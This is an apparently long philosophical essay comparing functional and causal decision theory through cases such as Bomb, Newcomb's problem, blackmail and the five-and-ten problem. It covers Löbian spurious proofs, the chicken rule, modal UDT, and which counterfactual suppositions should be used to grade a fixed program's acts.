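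The comparison with gambling doesn't quite fit, because the agent in Bomb can still take Right, while the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have landed. Global CDT also already ranks LEFT as the better policy by the prior, so the odds alone don't determine which act is right. Demski and MacAskill disagree about what makes an act right. Demski thinks an act is right if it belongs to the policy with the best prospects. MacAskill's main argument against this is the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which he says should be among the most basic constraints on any theory of choice.

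### A case without a freak error

In June 2026 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post repeats the Bomb case and adds one that doesn't depend on a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. In the new case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates a sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, he would painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. If she predicts that he would, she wakes him; otherwise, she leaves him asleep. Her predictions are 99.9% accurate.

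If waking is worth *W* and losing the leg costs *C*, and the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, the averages are:

- people who would cut: 0.999 × (*W* − *C*)
- people who would not: 0.001 × *W*

So if waking is worth even slightly more than the leg (*W* above roughly 1.001 × *C*), it is better to be someone who would cut. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT therefore implies that the person should cut thirty years later, when he is already awake and cutting can't make it any more likely that he woke up.

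This case is a bigger problem for FDT than Bomb is. An agent with FDT's policy almost never burns in Bomb, but here almost everyone with the policy who wakes up loses a leg. Demski's comparison to an unlucky gambler doesn't apply, because these people won their bet. The case is closer to Parfit's night in the desert, except that the rescued person gives up a leg instead of money and has no promise to keep.

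The post draws a general distinction between beneficial and rational dispositions. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails people for $100, but only people who would pay. Critics of FDT can agree that it is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, and still think that a person who is already being blackmailed should hand over the $100 if the alternative is ruin. The post argues that unless defenders of FDT have a reason to reject this distinction, their claim that FDT agents get more utility begs the question.

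Some defenders of FDT reply that a person facing the boxes can't be sure he isn't the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the person outside it. The point about consciousness helps less when the agent is a program, because a program's only evidence is its input, and the simulation gets the same input.

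The leg case shows how much a person may have to give up if policies determine which acts are right, but it doesn't disprove that view. Someone who already accepts Demski's standard can say that losing the leg was a fair exchange for waking up.

### "Don't Make Things Worse"

Garfinkel stated the intuition behind such cases as the principle Don't Make Things Worse, on which a decision that would definitely make things worse is not rational. He thinks it conflicts with another principle, No Self-Effacement, on which if a criterion makes it rational to commit to a procedure, that procedure produces only rational acts. In Bomb, it would be rational before the prediction to commit to a procedure that returns LEFT. Taking Left when the bomb is there is therefore rational under No Self-Effacement but not under Don't Make Things Worse.

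He reconstructs the argument from FDT's success against R_CDT like this:

1. Over a lifetime, agents who run P_CDT earn less expected utility than agents who run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run whichever procedure will earn them the most.
3. So agents should not run P_CDT.
4. If agents should not run a theory's procedure, the theory's criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps, at least in a world with enough predictors, so the argument depends on step 4, No Self-Effacement.

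Garfinkel gives up No Self-Effacement and keeps Don't Make Things Worse. His reason comes from his own version of Bomb, in which a transparent box contains a million dollars if the predictor thinks the agent will open it and a bomb if she thinks the agent won't. Opening the box when he can see the bomb inside strikes him as deeply irrational. But taking a pill beforehand that would turn him into someone who opens the box even then seems fairly sensible to him, because it makes the box far more likely to contain the million.

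One person in the thread objected that the general policy of obeying Don't Make Things Worse itself makes things worse. Another doubted that the intuition was precise enough to help R_CDT. It sounds just as obvious that a rational person wouldn't make a choice that would definitely make things worse, but this is a claim about persons, and Newcomb's problem puts it in doubt. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition was about acts. He called his preference for R_CDT tentative and said he didn't know what either side could appeal to beyond intuition.

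The intuition also seems to weaken as the stakes fall. Taking only one of two transparent boxes violates Don't Make Things Worse just as taking Left does, since it leaves behind $1,000 that the agent can see. Yet Bentham's Bulldog concedes that many people find one-boxing there intuitive. A reader of Elias Schmied's essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) said that he would give up a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but that he wouldn't burn to death for the same reason, though he recognised that this would leave him worse off overall. Anyone who accepted the principle without exceptions would refuse in both cases, so part of Bomb's force may come from the prospect of burning to death.

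### One question or two

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written academic papers about FDT, suggested a compromise in the comments on Schmied's essay. In his view, CDT is right about which act is rational, and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He takes Newcomb's problem to show that, contrary to what people naively expect, "the rational decision algorithm to choose doesn't output the rational act." He sees this as the familiar conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

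This is the simplest form of the two-standards view. It is more favorable to FDT than MacAskill is. He would judge procedures by their causal effects too, and he doubts that FDT would rank highest.

Neither of Easwaran's respondents accepted the compromise. Schmied replied that supporters of FDT and UDT are claiming something much stranger, that the act that looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. He thinks they are right but explain it badly. Yudkowsky objected that FDT evaluates the outputs of a fixed algorithm and doesn't treat the algorithm as something that someone could vary. He wrote that the output is what the algorithm itself is determining.

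If Easwaran were right about FDT, a causal decision theorist could accept it as advice for engineers and still two-box. But if Yudkowsky is right, FDT and CDT give conflicting answers about what to do in front of the bomb. Defenders of the two-standards view then have to show that FDT's answer about the act is wrong, because they can't assign FDT to a different level.

### When nobody can do both

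The hardest objection to the two-standards view applies especially to programs. Suppose the best program returns *a* in some situation, while the right act there is *b*. No agent can both be that program and do *b*. It seems odd to fault the program for failing to do *b* when any program that did *b* would be worse.

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), Robert Adams described Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres. Jack is so absorbed that he stays all day, misses his dinner and has to drive for hours in the dark. He would have been happier on balance if he had skipped some of the carvings and left earlier. But if he had kept calculating whether the next carving was worth the time, he would have enjoyed the whole visit less. The best motive for Jack therefore leads him to do some things that are not best.

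Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed, but if it were weaker she would find her work boring, which would be worse for her. Kate accepts the self-interest theory (S) and admits that her overwork is irrational, but she says the desire is worth having anyway. Parfit's Clare is a moral counterpart to Kate. Out of love, she benefits her own child when she could have given a stranger a much greater benefit. Consequentialism implies that her act is wrong, but also that it would be wrong for her to lose the love that led to it.

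Kate, Clare and Jack could each have acted differently. Kate agrees that nothing compels her to work so hard, and if she went to bed early one night she would still be Kate. In his reply to Gauthier, Parfit says that people could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if all that stopped them was their own desires or dispositions. This applies to people because they can survive a change in their dispositions. But if an agent is identical to its algorithm, it has no other part that could act against the algorithm, and a program that returned *b* would be a different agent.

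The objection becomes a contradiction if we assume that the agent ought to be the best program, that it ought to do *b*, and that an agent that ought to do each of two things must be able to do both. Supporters of the two-standards view can reject the first two assumptions, because ranking something as best does not imply that anyone ought to choose it. For example, the best job open to someone may be in Leeds and the best flat in Lisbon, and both rankings can be correct even though nobody could have that job and live in that flat. Similarly, Parfit holds that S can imply that a disposition is supremely rational without implying that anyone ought to have it.

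The rankings also usually guide different agents. An engineer chooses among programs, and a running program chooses among acts. If one agent has to make both choices, Parfit thinks it can't avoid acting irrationally and should do the best it can. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem can still choose its code before the prediction. If it installs a program that returns ONE, it will later make a mistake that costs $1,000. If it keeps a program that returns TWO, keeping it is a mistake that costs $979,000 on average. CDT implies that the agent makes a mistake either way, but also that it should install the program that returns ONE.

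Not everyone in ethics accepts separate rankings. Fred Feldman replied to Adams in 1993 that act and motive utilitarianism are consistent. In 2003 Bart Streumer argued that consequentialism can apply only to things that belong to a combination an agent can bring about, not to everything separately. Jack could perhaps keep his love of art and still leave the cathedral at four o'clock, but a program can occur only with its own output, so the best program cannot be combined with *b*. Under Streumer's restriction, ranking the possible combinations is therefore the same as ranking the programs, and the act no longer has a separate grade.

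That supports the one-standard view, but it doesn't support taking Left in Bomb. The possible combinations are a program that returns LEFT with the act of taking Left, and a program that returns RIGHT with the act of taking Right. The LEFT combination is better given the probabilities before the prediction. Once the bomb is in the box, the RIGHT combination is better, because the agent pays $100 instead of dying. Ranking programs and acts together doesn't settle which point in time to rank from, which is what Demski and MacAskill disagree about.

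Demski has also raised a problem for global CDT. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, he suggests treating "the output of the algorithm given these inputs" as an evaluative focal point. Global CDT would then imply that the best output for the inputs in Bomb is Left, provided that changing the output would also change what the predictor's simulation returned. But global CDT also implies that the right act is to take Right. If a program's act is its output, these are contradictory verdicts on the same thing.

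A defender of global CDT can answer that an output and an act are different things. An output is a value that the program produces whenever anyone runs it on the same input, as the predictor did in its simulation long ago. An act happens once, and taking Left on this occasion only sets off a bomb. This answer keeps the two grades separate, but it requires rejecting the claim that a program's choice is its output, which is a step in the argument for the one-standard view.

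## Why a deliberating program must still compare acts

The one-standard and two-standards views both describe how an engineer or a critic would grade a program from outside. The deliberation view starts from what happens while the program is running. Partway through a run, the longer of the two programs for Newcomb's problem has calculated the average winnings from ONE and from TWO but hasn't returned anything. It now has to compare the two numbers to determine which act to return, and until it does, there is no output to grade.

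A deliberating program still has to compare acts, even though its code and input determine its answer in advance. Similarly, 6288 + 1048 has only one possible answer, but a calculator still has to do the addition to display it. If a programmer deleted the comparison because its result was already determined, the program would be a different one and might return a different answer.

### What a planner could do

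Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, expected people to object that a machine can't make choices, because it couldn't have done anything else. That is step 4 of the case for the one-standard view. His reply begins with the simple planning programs of early AI research. A planner has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. It lists the states it has found a way to reach, and it has a plan once the goal is on the list. For example, if it has routes from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list.

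The planner has to treat all its basic actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky thinks the ordinary word "could" expresses the same label. Saying that I could reach some state means that I have found actions that would take me there if I chose them. In this sense a man at the edge of a cliff could jump even if his brain makes it physically impossible that he will choose to, because "could" describes only what would follow if he did choose to.

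John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, similarly argued in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) that a deterministic mechanism can use a non-deterministic theory as a computational device to generate alternatives, then choose among them. A program's model of Newcomb's problem can list two choices in this way, although the program will only ever make one of them.

Step 4 is therefore false in the planner's sense of "could", which is the one the program uses. This doesn't require the machine to be random. Yudkowsky points out that someone who decided at random could hardly claim to be in control.

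He also claims that a decision algorithm can't skip the search and simply return its one possible output. That is too strong if it covers every program that makes a choice. The one-line program `return ONE` does this, and it collects the million. The programmer may have compared the options before the program ran, but the program itself doesn't. The deliberation view applies only to programs that compare the options themselves.

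Yudkowsky distinguishes the planner's "could" from another use of the word. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has some probability, not that I can have one whenever I want. Both uses usually apply during deliberation, because an agent that is still evaluating an act normally hasn't ruled it out. Yudkowsky even says that an agent can only decide by passing through a state in which it doesn't yet know what it will decide. But a program that can read its own code might work out its choice before it has finished evaluating the options.

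### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example of what can then go wrong is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants only money, so it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a reasonable-looking program that takes the five. It knows its own code and the code of its very simple universe, and it reasons by searching for proofs. In outline:

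```
agent():
    search for proofs of "taking 5 pays x, and taking 10 pays y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

universe():
    return whatever agent() returns
```

The values of x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search is long enough, the program always takes the five, even though it seems the search should never find a proof that taking the five yields more. Without such a proof, the program would reach its last line and take the ten.

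The explanation depends on two facts about logic. One is that, in logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So when the agent doesn't take the ten, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" are both true. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

The other is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some sentence S, then it can also prove S. The system can therefore prove such a statement only about sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect a good system to prove it about every sentence, including false ones.

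Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The agent's proof system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search will find it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the five.
3. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
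5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof, takes the five and gets $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and its claim that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten is true. But the claim is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved the claim. More time to think doesn't help, since a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

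This program looks only for proofs that favour the five, so the example may seem rigged. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this breaks the symmetry, and they consider a fairer program that looks for any proof about both bills and takes whichever bill the proof favours. Its choice depends on the order of the search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because in this universe it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone makes the universe program harder to predict without changing its behaviour, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that bypasses the complicated code.

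*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies the self-knowledge that causes the problem. To infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it, the system must be able to prove a good deal about the order in which the agent searches. In particular, it must be able to prove that the agent would find a proof of "taking the ten pays $0" before any proof of a different payoff for the ten. Without some such requirement, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and the system would be inconsistent.

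Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To evaluate an act, they may calculate how likely each result is given the act, which means dividing by the act's probability. If an agent is certain that it won't take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero.

Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do is an obvious remedy, but the reason for the uncertainty can distort its estimates. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would also be insane and many other things would go badly. It therefore expects the right-hand path to end in disaster. If it always goes left for that reason, it has made a mistake, even though every probability it uses may be accurate.

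Another remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each act leads to. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. The applicant would be rejected if it stole as a settled practice, but it might still be hired if it stole only as a rare random experiment, because the interviewer might not foresee the theft or might excuse it as an anomaly. The agent therefore learns from its experiments what follows from stealing unpredictably, when it needs to know what follows from stealing as a settled practice.

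People looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside have no such trouble. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the usual description of a decision problem leaves a gap where the agent goes. Anyone can fill the gap with a program that takes the ten and see that it gets $10, which is how a builder compares options. The agent can't compare them this way so easily, because it is part of the universe it is reasoning about.

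### Taking any act that the program has ruled out

In 2011 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev published a repair, which he credited to Vladimir Nesov and himself. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given statement has a proof in some formal system. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act.
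2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system proves the agent will get if it takes that act.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe." If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the step never takes effect. If the system proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. So a sound system contains no such proof, and the agent can't reach a spurious conclusion about the ten by first proving that it won't take it.

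Slepnev applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own code and is never wrong. From the code of the universe alone, the system can prove that returning ONE pays $1,000,000 and that returning TWO pays $1,000. It can't also prove a different payoff for ONE, such as $42. If it could, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't return ONE. Step 1 would then make the agent return ONE, contradicting the proof. The agent therefore finds only one payoff for each choice, and it returns ONE.

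This gives the deliberator's "could" a precise meaning. The agent is a fixed program in a deterministic universe, and someone who assumes that the system is sound can prove which act the agent will take. The system itself can't prove this (as Slepnev puts it, "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach"), so all the agent's options remain consistent with everything the system proves.

The repair has drawbacks. If the system can't prove any payoff for one of the acts, Slepnev's agent breaks down. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge, and says it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. (A related use of Löb's theorem makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor.) The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities.

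But Benson-Tilsen also proves that some agents need something like the chicken rule. These agents test the possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and record the first one that the system can prove. Suppose that an agent first tests $5 for taking the five and $0 for taking the ten. It will take the five, for the same Löbian reason as before. Now suppose that for both acts it first tests a payoff higher than any it could really get. If the system proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove, vacuously, that taking the ten pays this amount, and the agent would take the ten. This search order is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen shows that no other order guarantees these agents the best available act whatever the true payoffs are.

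Later versions build the rule into the search. Modal UDT replaces the imaginary device with provability logic, which deals with what formal systems can prove and in which a computer can always work out the answer. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether any act provably leads to each one, and takes the first act that does. If it finds no such act, it takes a default act.

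In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT starts with the $10 outcome, proves that taking the ten leads to it, and stops, so it never checks whether taking the ten pays nothing. A spurious proof that taking the five pays $10 would make the program take the five and get only $5, so a sound system has no such proof. Some vacuous truths remain, though. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which develops a similar approach, notes that an act the agent doesn't take may still imply several different outcomes.

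*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well on provably fair problems as any rival theory that can be written in the same logic, provided modal UDT's proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival would do and get. A problem is fair if two agents that take the same act get the same outcome.

When a problem doesn't meet these conditions, modal UDT can have a definite value for every option and still choose badly. Suppose act B always pays $5, and act A pays $10 unless the program's system can prove that the program won't take A, in which case A pays nothing. A program that took A without any reasoning would get $10, but modal UDT takes B. Its system can't prove its own soundness, and in every situation the system allows where the program takes A, the system has falsely proved that it won't. The system therefore proves that A pays nothing.

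The circularity in Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. It cooperates if it finds a proof, within some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. When DupocBot plays its own copy, the statement it is trying to prove is true only if the search succeeds. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, if the maximum length is large enough, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate. DupocBot gets this result without comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

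### Predicting an act while deciding on it

The chicken rule keeps an agent's proofs about its own choice out of its deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already argued for a similar restriction on other grounds. They held that an agent deciding between acts should not assign probabilities to those acts, because it cannot predict its choice while still making it.

James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, disagrees. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), he discusses a case from Andy Egan in which agents need to predict their own acts. An assassin is aiming at King Alfred. Killing him would be worth 10 to her, shooting and missing would be worth −10, and not shooting would be worth 0. In her population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so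 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't.

If the assassin starts with a 30% probability that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is better than the 0 she gets from not shooting. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so deciding to shoot would raise her probability to 75%, and shooting would then be worth −5. If she decides not to shoot, the probability drops to 12.5% and shooting is worth 7.5, so either decision gives her a reason to prefer the other.

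Egan thinks that CDT wrongly requires the assassin to shoot. Joyce replies that CDT requires her to value shooting at 4 on her initial beliefs, but forbids her to act on that value until she has taken in all the relevant evidence, including evidence about what she is likely to do. The more she leans towards shooting, the more she should suspect that she has the lesion. Her beliefs settle when the probability of the lesion is 50%. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may rationally do either.

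During this process, the probabilities she assigns to her acts are predictions of her own behaviour, and she uses them in deliberating. How likely she is to shoot in the end depends on how she revises her other beliefs. One method gives 40% and another 60%. Joyce leans towards the first but says he has no principled argument against the second.

Joyce sums up his view in a slogan: "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" But on his account, the assassin's state of mind is fit to act on only when it takes full account of what each act is likely to cause, so she must evaluate shooting and not shooting to reach it. The slogan therefore doesn't support the one-standard view, even with states of mind in place of programs.

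In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues that even complete certainty that I will do something leaves room for deciding to do it, because no amount of evidence that I will do it amounts to a decision. She distinguishes the question of whether I will do something from the question of whether to do it, which calls for different reasons. Evidence that my opponent is the better player is a reason to think I will lose a match, while a bribe is a reason to lose it on purpose.

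In one of Hieronymi's examples, a woman who struggles to keep up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make sure that every day at 7:30 she decides to go for a walk. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, fine, she'll go for a walk. Hieronymi thinks the woman doesn't need to lose that confidence at any point to make the decision.

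An outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. That outcome is uncertain, but no decision affects it. She accepts that a decision always closes off an alternative, but denies that the agent must take the alternative seriously as something that might happen. For example, someone who settles whether two times two is four rules out the answer "no" without having to imagine a world in which it is correct.

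If Hieronymi is right, Yudkowsky was wrong to say that agents must go through a state of not knowing what they will decide, and the deliberation view doesn't need that claim. A program could know its output and still have to compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about people. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the five, such as that she would have to be blind, and still take the ten. Such beliefs become harmful only when they are about the better option.

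This suggests that self-knowledge alone doesn't explain why the five-and-ten agent fails. Hieronymi's walker has two separate sources of reasons, evidence about the chip and the attractions of a walk. The proof-searching agent has only one, because it settles what it will do and what each bill is worth by the same kind of proof. The fact that it won't take the ten can therefore become its evidence that the ten is worthless. The chicken rule prevents this by making that prediction unprovable in the system. A program with some other way of valuing the ten might not need the rule.

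### Whose standard the comparison uses

The deliberation view answers the claim that "which act?" is a meaningless question for a program, but it doesn't show that a program's acts have a standard of their own. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* distinguishes decision procedures from criteria of rightness, and comparing options is a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness might require the program to return the option that wins its comparison, or it might imply that this choice is wrong.

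Agents that follow rival decision theories all compare acts. In Newcomb's problem, a program that follows CDT compares ONE with TWO and returns TWO, while Slepnev's agent compares them and returns ONE. The need to compare acts therefore gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Programs that compare nothing also raise a problem for anyone who wants to derive a standard for acts from deliberation. The short program for Newcomb's problem returns ONE without comparing the two choices, and the long one returns ONE after comparing them. If an act could be judged on its own only because the agent had deliberated about it, the long program's choice could be right or wrong, but the short program's identical choice could not. But a critic who thinks that taking one box wastes $1,000 would say so about both choices.

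Supporters of the one-standard view can therefore accept everything in the five-and-ten problem. The agent that takes the five ranks $5 above $0 and returns the higher-ranked act, so by its own comparison it has done nothing wrong. They can say that the fault is in its search, and that a program with the chicken rule would have got $10. Supporters of the two-standards view will say that the act was wrong too, because this agent would have got $10 if it had taken the ten. But the agent has a valid proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. To say that it acted wrongly, they need a different sense of "if" from the one in the proof.

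## What is imagined when a fixed program is supposed to act otherwise

If the five-and-ten agent acted wrongly, it would have done better by taking the ten. Criticizing an act requires a comparison like this with an alternative, but a fixed program never returns the alternative output. The critic has to suppose that it did, and there is more than one way to suppose this. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* similarly argues that any comparison between decision theories relies on some counterfactual, and that the choice of counterfactual makes a huge difference to which theory looks better.

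### One program under three suppositions

The short program for Newcomb's problem returns ONE when the predictor is 99% accurate, and it wins $990,000 on average. Would it have done better to return TWO? The question could mean any of these:

- The function supposition: the program's function returns TWO on this input everywhere that anyone computes it, including in the predictor's model. FDT compares options in this way. Since the function in fact returns ONE, the supposition is a counterpossible.
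- The glitch supposition: the code and its history stay as they are, and only this one output differs, as if a cosmic ray had flipped ONE to TWO on its way out. Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT asks agents to imagine something like this.
- The replacement supposition: a different program, which returns TWO, had been running all along, and the predictor read that program's code instead.

They lead to these averages:

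| Supposition | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average winnings from TWO | Compared with ONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1% | $11,000 | $979,000 less |
| Glitch | 99% | $991,000 | $1,000 more |
| Replacement | 1% | $11,000 | $979,000 less |

Under the glitch supposition, the predictor has modelled a program that returns ONE, so the opaque box is probably full, and TWO wins an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If the program returns TWO, the opaque box is full only 1% of the time, and a glitch that changed the output to ONE would reduce the average winnings from $11,000 to $10,000. The glitch supposition favours TWO by $1,000 whichever program is running, so it evaluates the act separately from the program, and the best program can produce an act that is evaluated as bad.

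The other two suppositions reproduce the engineer's averages for whole programs. If a program has the best possible entry for this input, its act can't be wrong. Much of the dispute between the one-standard and two-standards views is therefore about which supposition a critic should use.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes part of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz (2018) rejects their claim that causal decision theorists imagine a body that disobeys its own decision function. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returned one-boxing too.

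David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals allows this. As Boris Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Lewis's imagined world matches the real one until the act or shortly before it. It then diverges through a small "miracle", a violation of the real laws of nature, and obeys those laws from then on.

For a program, the miracle could flip the output or rewrite a line of code a second before the program runs. In the second case the new code returns TWO, so the supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. But the predictor read the old code, so TWO still wins $991,000. The glitch supposition and the replacement supposition therefore differ in how far back the change goes, and in particular in whether the predictor reads the changed code.

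Neither miracle changes the choice of an agent that is identical to its algorithm. A critic who supposes a glitch has to think of the agent as something that can survive it, such as the machine.

### Supposing false mathematics

Schwarz's main complaint about FDT is that nobody has a good model of supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. In such a proof they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, then if the program returned TWO, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

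*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that it doesn't help FDT to have the agent consider only the closest impossible world, the one that differs least from ours. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 may have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. The agent would then be comparing a likely million dollars with a universe that contains no boxes.

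Schwarz also doubts that the probabilities make sense. When the agent supposes that its function returns TWO, it presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic, applied to the code, entails that the function returns ONE. The agent is then certain of some axioms and certain that one of their consequences is false, which no ordinary probability function allows.

This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a representation theorem of Joyce's to FDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz points out that Joyce's theorem assumes an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

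Even if these problems have solutions, the supposition doesn't settle what the program would return in other cases. A program that returned TWO against a predictor who is 99% accurate might have a higher threshold and also return TWO against one who is 98% accurate, or it might make a single exception at 99%. Schwarz argues that FDT needs to hold the other outputs fixed. Otherwise it will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

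In his reply to MacAskill's critique, Demski wrote that the problems that make FDT's recommendations indeterminate also affect other theories, and that FDT was an attempt to address them directly. He gave the example of EDT, which has serious trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own acts. He also said that the FDT paper deliberately focused on hard cases involving logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts such as what a computation returns. For many simpler cases he recommended UDT, which can rank policies by their prior expected value without supposing anything false about mathematics.

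Logical uncertainty weakens the complaint about incoherence. A program that must bet on the trillionth digit of pi before calculating it has to spread its probability over ten digits, although nine of them are mathematically impossible. Any reasoner with limited time has to do this, whatever its decision theory. But the program doesn't know which nine are impossible, whereas a critic looking back at the Newcomb program knows that it returned ONE. The critic would have to reason from the program's uncertainty before it finished, or find a way to suppose something known to be false.

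A causal decision theorist who imagines another act in a deterministic world also has to give up some known fact about the past or the laws of nature. Lewis's account at least gives a rule for this, which is to keep nearly all of the past and allow a small miracle. FDT has no comparable rule for mathematics, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open problem.

### Grading an act by worlds where it never happens

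Another of Schwarz's objections would remain even if we had a perfect theory of counterpossibles. In his blackmail case, a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, which Schwarz thinks is insane.

Suppose that the victim is a program, that ruin would cost it $100,000, and that the blackmailer threatens only programs that she predicts will pay. She is wrong once in a million times. The program's average losses are:

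- if it returns PAY when threatened: almost exactly $1
- if it returns REFUSE when threatened: 0.000001 × $100,000 = $0.10

FDT therefore prefers REFUSE by 90 cents. Under the glitch supposition, the threat has already arrived, so refusing costs $100,000 and paying costs $1. (With a blackmailer who was wrong once in a thousand times, returning REFUSE would cost $100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying too.)

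But REFUSE does well on average only because the threat almost never comes, and when it doesn't, the program doesn't refuse anything. FDT rates the act highly because of worlds in which the program never performs it. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be a theory about what would happen if the agent performed the act, because if the agent were to refuse, it would trivially be true that it refused. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about such conditionals and say instead that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it in this problem.

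An engineer would find nothing odd about the calculation. An entry in a program's policy can be valuable because the program never has to use it, just as a lock can be valuable on a door that no burglar tries. The objection shows that FDT's supposition evaluates the policy entry. Demski and MacAskill disagree over whether, in Bomb, that evaluation also applies to the one refusal that actually happens.

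### A different program all along

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs agents to suppose false mathematics. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents return TWO, so this supposition is consistent. The agent would still evaluate refusal by considering worlds in which no threat arrives, but would not have to imagine anything impossible.

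Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes. They say that an FDT agent can't just imagine that she implements a different function. She must also imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as if it behaved like the different one, which again requires a counterpossible.

The strength of this reply depends on the case. Newcomb's predictor reads the program's code, so different code would have caused her to make a different prediction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the connection between the players may be weaker. If one programmer wrote the code and copied it into both rooms, a critic can suppose that she wrote something else, which changes both copies. But if two programmers wrote the same code independently, changing the code in one room would not change it in the other. The replacement supposition favours defecting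 in this second version, while the function supposition favours cooperating in both.

The function supposition can also change too much. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all.

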